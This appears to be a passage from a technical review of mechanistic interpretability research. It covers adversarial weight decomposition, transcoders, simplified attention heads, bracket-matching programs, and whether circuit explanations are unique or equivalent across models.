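The adversary does far more damage, raising the KL divergence to 0.83 with 20 steps to search for harmful strengths and to 25 with 160 steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability could score at most 10.8, so the 160-step result is much worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because unused pieces add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. A strong enough adversary can keep the noise that points one way and remove the rest.

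They also compared their pieces with transcoders, which replace each MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. When they replaced all four MLPs, their pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But their method trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When they trained both methods on the same objective, this advantage disappeared, although their pieces did better on tests that differed from the training objective.

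Transcoders also tend to split one feature into many narrower ones when they have more units. By contrast, the number of rank-one pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the researchers allowed eight times as many. This suggests that the count reflects something about the model and not just the number of pieces allowed.

### Whether people can interpret the pieces

To test how interpretable their pieces were, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it did not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. The pieces did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

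The result may not carry over to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one matrix from each of three models and compared it with their own method. A random guess would be right about the intruder 20% of the time.

| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
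| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In all three models, removing the adversarial method's pieces suppressed a chosen feature no more precisely than removing random pieces did. These results come from Cao and colleagues, who have a competing method and tested single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole network. But the scores stayed near chance in the larger models even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importances.

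Their own method ties each piece to a feature in the residual stream and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back through the rest of the network. However, the method has no adversary, and its objective doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights. The pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to trust that the unused ones don't matter.

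### Previous-token attention across several heads

A layer usually has one large query matrix that produces the queries for all its heads. A rank-one piece of this matrix reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to every head's query at once. The same is true of keys. If $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces, the score in head $h$ is

$$a^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,c'}(V_c^\top y_i)\left[(U_c^h)^\top R_{i-j}\,U_{c'}^h\right](V_{c'}^\top y_j)$$

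where $U_c^h$ is the part of the piece that belongs to head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that this model uses to represent distance. Only the number in square brackets differs between heads.

In the model's second layer, one head gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and several others give it a substantial share. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query piece, which matters at 97% of positions, and one key piece, which matters at almost 100%. Since both are nearly always on, their contribution to the attention score depends mostly on distance and is largest for recent tokens. The pair therefore acts like a softer version of the library's "k == q-1". Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on it.

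The heads' OV matrices mostly read different parts of the residual stream, which weakly suggests that each head moves different information about the recent tokens.

The ablation shows that these heads all depend on the same direction in the stream, but not that they have to share a piece. Separate pieces, one per head, could read that direction and add up to exactly the same weights, though the sparsity terms in the training objective favour a single piece.

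The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they draw attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The pieces that link "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" are more concentrated, working mainly in one head with a smaller contribution from a second.

### Predicting "her" after "The princess lost"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible, first without an adversary. Six pieces were enough, and raised the probability to 0.895. They form two pathways:

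- One starts at "princess" and carries information about gender to the next position through attention in the last layer.
- The other starts at "lost" and uses the third layer's MLP to promote pronouns.

These six pieces are only part of the explanation. They can produce "her" on their own, but they can't counteract the rest of the network when it makes other words more likely. When an adversary controlled the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and with these the probability was still 0.443. The researchers didn't try to interpret all 150.

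They got similar results for "The prince lost", where the adversarial search kept 160 pieces, 95 of them shared with the first prompt. When they ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces found for the prince, the model predicted "his". The full model also predicted "his" when they removed the piece that carries gender. The model therefore seems to predict "his" by default unless something indicates a woman.

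### Editing one piece by hand

A piece has separate reading and writing directions, so a person can change its output without changing which inputs activate it. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not to ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with the direction that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

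The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few pieces specifically for emoticons. So the edit shows that a person can change a model in a planned way through one piece, but it doesn't show how often a suitable piece exists.

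### Learned pieces compared with a library

The pieces and the remainder add up exactly to each decomposed matrix, so no matrix has to stay unmatched. But unlike an expression such as "k == q-1", a new piece has no meaning until somebody studies it. Each piece of a 768 × 768 matrix consists of 1,536 numbers in the raw coordinates of the residual stream, and its label comes from the texts on which it matters. Labels can be wrong, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that their automatic labels missed some pieces that respond to a token's position near the start of the text.

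The two approaches also define simplicity differently. The identity matrix is a single primitive, but a rank-64 matrix can't be the sum of fewer than 64 rank-one pieces. A head that matches tokens through a scaled identity would therefore split into dozens of pieces, and someone would have to notice that they belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues' method for grouping pieces only considers those that matter at the same position, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key pieces work at different positions.

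A D-RASP program also contains its own conditions, and anyone can run it without the original network. But the learned pieces need the second network to determine when each one matters. Based on its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has interpreted it.

### What this means for replacing one head at a time

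If five heads all attend to recent tokens, replacing one with an inaccurate program may raise perplexity only slightly, because the other four are unchanged. A small rise would then be weak evidence that the program is accurate.

Because each head's scores are sums of terms, it might be possible to replace one operation in all heads at once. For recent-token attention, a simple function of distance would replace one term of the sum in each head, and the other terms would stay as trained. The replacement would have to happen before the softmax, where the terms still add up, whereas Hayes and colleagues' programs predict the attention pattern after the softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues removed such terms but didn't replace them with code, and their evidence for shared attention comes from one layer of one small model.

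## Does a replacement that fits also explain?

Even if a short program gives the same answers as a network, the network may not run that program. The program may stop matching on kinds of input that nobody tested, and a different program may match just as well.

### Simplified heads on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of balanced brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and the model had to predict the right closing bracket. The second layer's head does this mainly by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

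The researchers then simplified this head without retraining the model. In one version, they collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and kept only their largest singular directions. In another, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres. A third version, one-hot attention, put all the attention on the highest-scoring position and needed no data to fit.

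In the table below, a structure is the order of opening and closing brackets, whatever their kind, so "([])" and "[()]" have the same structure.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Head cut from 32 dimensions to 4 | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | 100% | Same prediction nearly always | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Often a different prediction | Close match |
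| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Tested only on familiar structures, the four-dimensional head would have seemed an almost perfect replacement. When it erred, it usually attended to a position an even number of places from the right one, which suggests that it kept track of whether a depth was odd or even but represented the exact depth less precisely. The largest singular directions are those along which the keys and queries vary most, but a feature that varies little can still be essential for difficult inputs.

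One-hot attention has the opposite fault. On very deep strings, the original head often gives the right bracket the most attention but gives other brackets too much, so the model gets the answer wrong. The simplified head puts all its attention on the right bracket in these cases, so it predicts success where the model fails. The D-RASP primitives, with their entries of 10,000, could have the same fault.

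Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that behaves like an induction head. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the nearest few characters. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

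These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that replacing a whole circuit could produce larger gaps, and that fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of them.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues partly follow that suggestion in their D-RASP work, but they pruned using the longer inputs, so only the model had not seen them before. Fitting each program on lengths up to 100 and testing it on lengths from 101 to 150 would be closer to Friedman and colleagues' test. Proved bounds avoid the problem of untested inputs, but so far they work only for very small models or narrow guarantees.

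### Two programs that part at the fifth bracket

Two programs can be hard to tell apart even when one relies on exact depth and the other only on whether the depth is odd or even. Suppose the task is to predict which closing bracket could come next in a sequence with two kinds of bracket, ( ) and [ ]. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Both programs store the depth at every position, attend to one opening bracket at or before the current position, and output the matching closing bracket.

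- Program A attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position.
- Program B attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth is odd when the current depth is odd, and even when it is even.

This is what they do on the string "(":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | [ | ] | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A attends to position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
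| B attends to position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A's answer | ) | ] | ] | ] | ) |
| B's answer | ) | ] | ] | ] | ] |

At position 5, only the first bracket is still open, so A is right and B is wrong. B fails only if a string opens two nested brackets inside one that is already open, then closes both, which takes at least five brackets. The programs therefore agree on every string of up to four brackets. They disagree on four of the 136 valid ways to begin a string with five brackets, so their match accuracy at that length is 97%, which would pass a 90% threshold.

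The test strings have to be more deeply nested as well as longer to distinguish the programs. If the brackets never nest more than two deep, an odd depth is always 1 and a nonzero even depth is always 2, so the programs agree at every length.

In D-RASP, program A would use the identity matrix to compare depths, and program B would use a matrix linking depths that are both even or both odd. Because the search tries the identity first, it would return "k == q" on shallow strings even if the network had learned program B.

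### Different weights for the same brackets

Two networks can also solve a task perfectly, on inputs of any length, in different ways and with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this for bracket strings of limited depth, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one attention pattern or one weight matrix at a time.

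They assume that the second layer receives the kind and depth of each bracket from the first. They conclude that for the second layer's attention to be right at every length, the two brackets in each matched pair must cancel out in the head's output. Inserting the same matched pair into a string again and again doesn't change the right answer. But if each pair added something to the output, a thousand pairs would add a thousand times as much, and after layer normalization almost no information would remain about which bracket is still open.

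Write $o$ and $c$ for the first layer's outputs at an opening bracket and its partner, and $q$ and $q'$ for its outputs at any two closing brackets that act as queries. The condition on the QK matrix is

$$(q-q')^\top Q^\top K\,(o-c)=0$$

The difference between the two partners' scores must be the same for every query. The value vectors can then compensate for that difference so that the pair cancels.

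Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which gives every position equal attention. Take the string "([]". With equal attention, "[" can add a vector that records its kind and depth, and "]" can subtract the same vector. This leaves only the vector for "(" at depth 1, which the MLP turns into ")". Another network could solve the same string with a head that attends directly to "(". Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy on the task.

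For the uniform model, the program "attend equally to everything" has a perfect IoU but doesn't explain how the model matches brackets. This is a problem for methods that replace only the attention pattern, such as Hayes and colleagues'. A D-RASP program also includes the values and the MLP, so it would show where the matching happens.

The researchers also trained ordinary two-layer models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets. All the models had at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The comparison with random patterns can mislead, because those spread their attention thinly, whereas two sharply focused patterns that disagree at just one position have a squared difference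 of 2. The patterns that Wen and colleagues display are better evidence of variety, and most don't single out the last unmatched bracket.

When the researchers fixed the first layer to provide only each bracket's kind and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. So the variety depends a lot on how much freedom the network has. In the ten-seed comparisons, D-RASP programs also agreed more on some tasks than on others.

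In a second theorem, this one about weight matrices, Wen and colleagues show that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer, which one can uncover by setting some of the weights to zero. Half of the large network's layers compute the approximation, and the others pass their input along unchanged. Since these idle layers can be anywhere, any chosen matrix could belong to one of them. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have the same matrix in that place, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it.

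The theorem shows only that such networks exist, not that training tends to produce them. It also doesn't rule out understanding a network by studying all its parts together, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict such work.

The balance condition was useful in practice. Models trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. Adding a penalty whenever a balanced string placed before the input changed the model's output made matched pairs cancel more completely and improved accuracy on the long strings. A property of the whole layer was a better guide to behaviour than whether its attention pattern looked sensible.

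### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation can pass the standard tests of interpretability. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes. They call two explanations incompatible if the two have the same purpose and simplify in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

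In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on their own. Together they had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The number is so large partly because one neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5 as "true". Each choice changes what the later neurons seem to compute, and several combinations of choices can be consistent through to the output.

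The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still did not leave a single interpretation.

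XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so it is an easy test to pass. A program for copying strings has to match the network on far more inputs, which rules out many more alternatives. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons they use, which a D-RASP program doesn't specify. Adversarial removal, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, is also a stricter test, but none of these tests guarantees a single explanation.

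### Different circuits in pretrained models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether repeated searches find the same one. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are all for a copying task, in which a Pythia model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections.

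The circuits differed in structure but not in function. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

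To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, deleting components confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different parts. Their tests then found differences in both structure and function.

A common shortcut for running a circuit keeps all the outgoing connections from the circuit's components, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

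Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one of the paper's experiments, zeroing and resampling the same neurons led to completely opposite conclusions about them.

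Two different circuits may implement the same mechanism or different ones, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's inputs to check.

### Testing whether two models share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare models without first working out what either does. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

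Their test makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then asks whether a model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "similar" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. If both models use the same algorithm, each outcome should be about equally likely. Over $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, let $s$ be the number of times a model is closer to its own variant. The score is

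$$1-\left|\frac sn-1\right|$$

It is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

The researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. They made 100 networks for each program and found that networks with the same program scored high when compared with each other. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 as a group, while sorting programs compared with counting programs averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected the similarity between different programs that sort.

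They then tried GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The test still depends on knowing which parts of a model don't matter, and here that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. If those circuits are wrong, the variants may not preserve the algorithm.

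McCann's study of rotated models provides only limited evidence that separate training runs reach the same solution. In small models trained on brackets, a feature dictionary from one copy captured 98% to 99% of the variation in another copy's activations after rotation. But the same kind of dictionary captured 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance, so a high score is weak evidence that the models share particular features. In Pythia-70m, the activity of individual features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between copies after rotation.

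The bracket models' weights did not line up under any rotation that McCann tried, even though the copies shared input and output weights. The effects of removing each component correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 between copies. The results, from models with at most 71 million parameters, are modest evidence that separately trained models contain similar information in rotated form, but not that they process it in the same steps.

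### Equivalent at which level?

Whether two programs are the same depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva point out that any two networks that give the same answers are equivalent if the description can treat the whole network as a single step, but only identical networks are equivalent if it has to include every weight. A useful comparison needs a level of detail in between, and the researchers have to say which level they are using.

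Programs A and B give the same answers and attend to the same brackets on strings nested at most two deep, so it is true of both that the head finds the last unmatched bracket. Only A compares exact depths, and tests on strings this shallow can't confirm that the head does so.

An intervention could tell programs A and B apart. In "([]", the last position and the "(" both have depth 1. If a researcher changes the stored depth of "(" to 3, program A no longer finds a match, while program B still attends to "(" because 3 is also odd. However, shallow strings never produce a depth of 3, so the experiment puts the network in a state it wouldn't normally enter.

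Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised a related worry, arguing that changing a network's activations can switch on normally dormant pathways and create an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

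Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For a person who works only with shallow strings, A and B are equally good. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. It gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. If such a symmetry only changes which neurons do which job, a program that leaves out the neurons' locations would be the same for both explanations. Leaving out the locations would not help with A and B, which would still be different programs.
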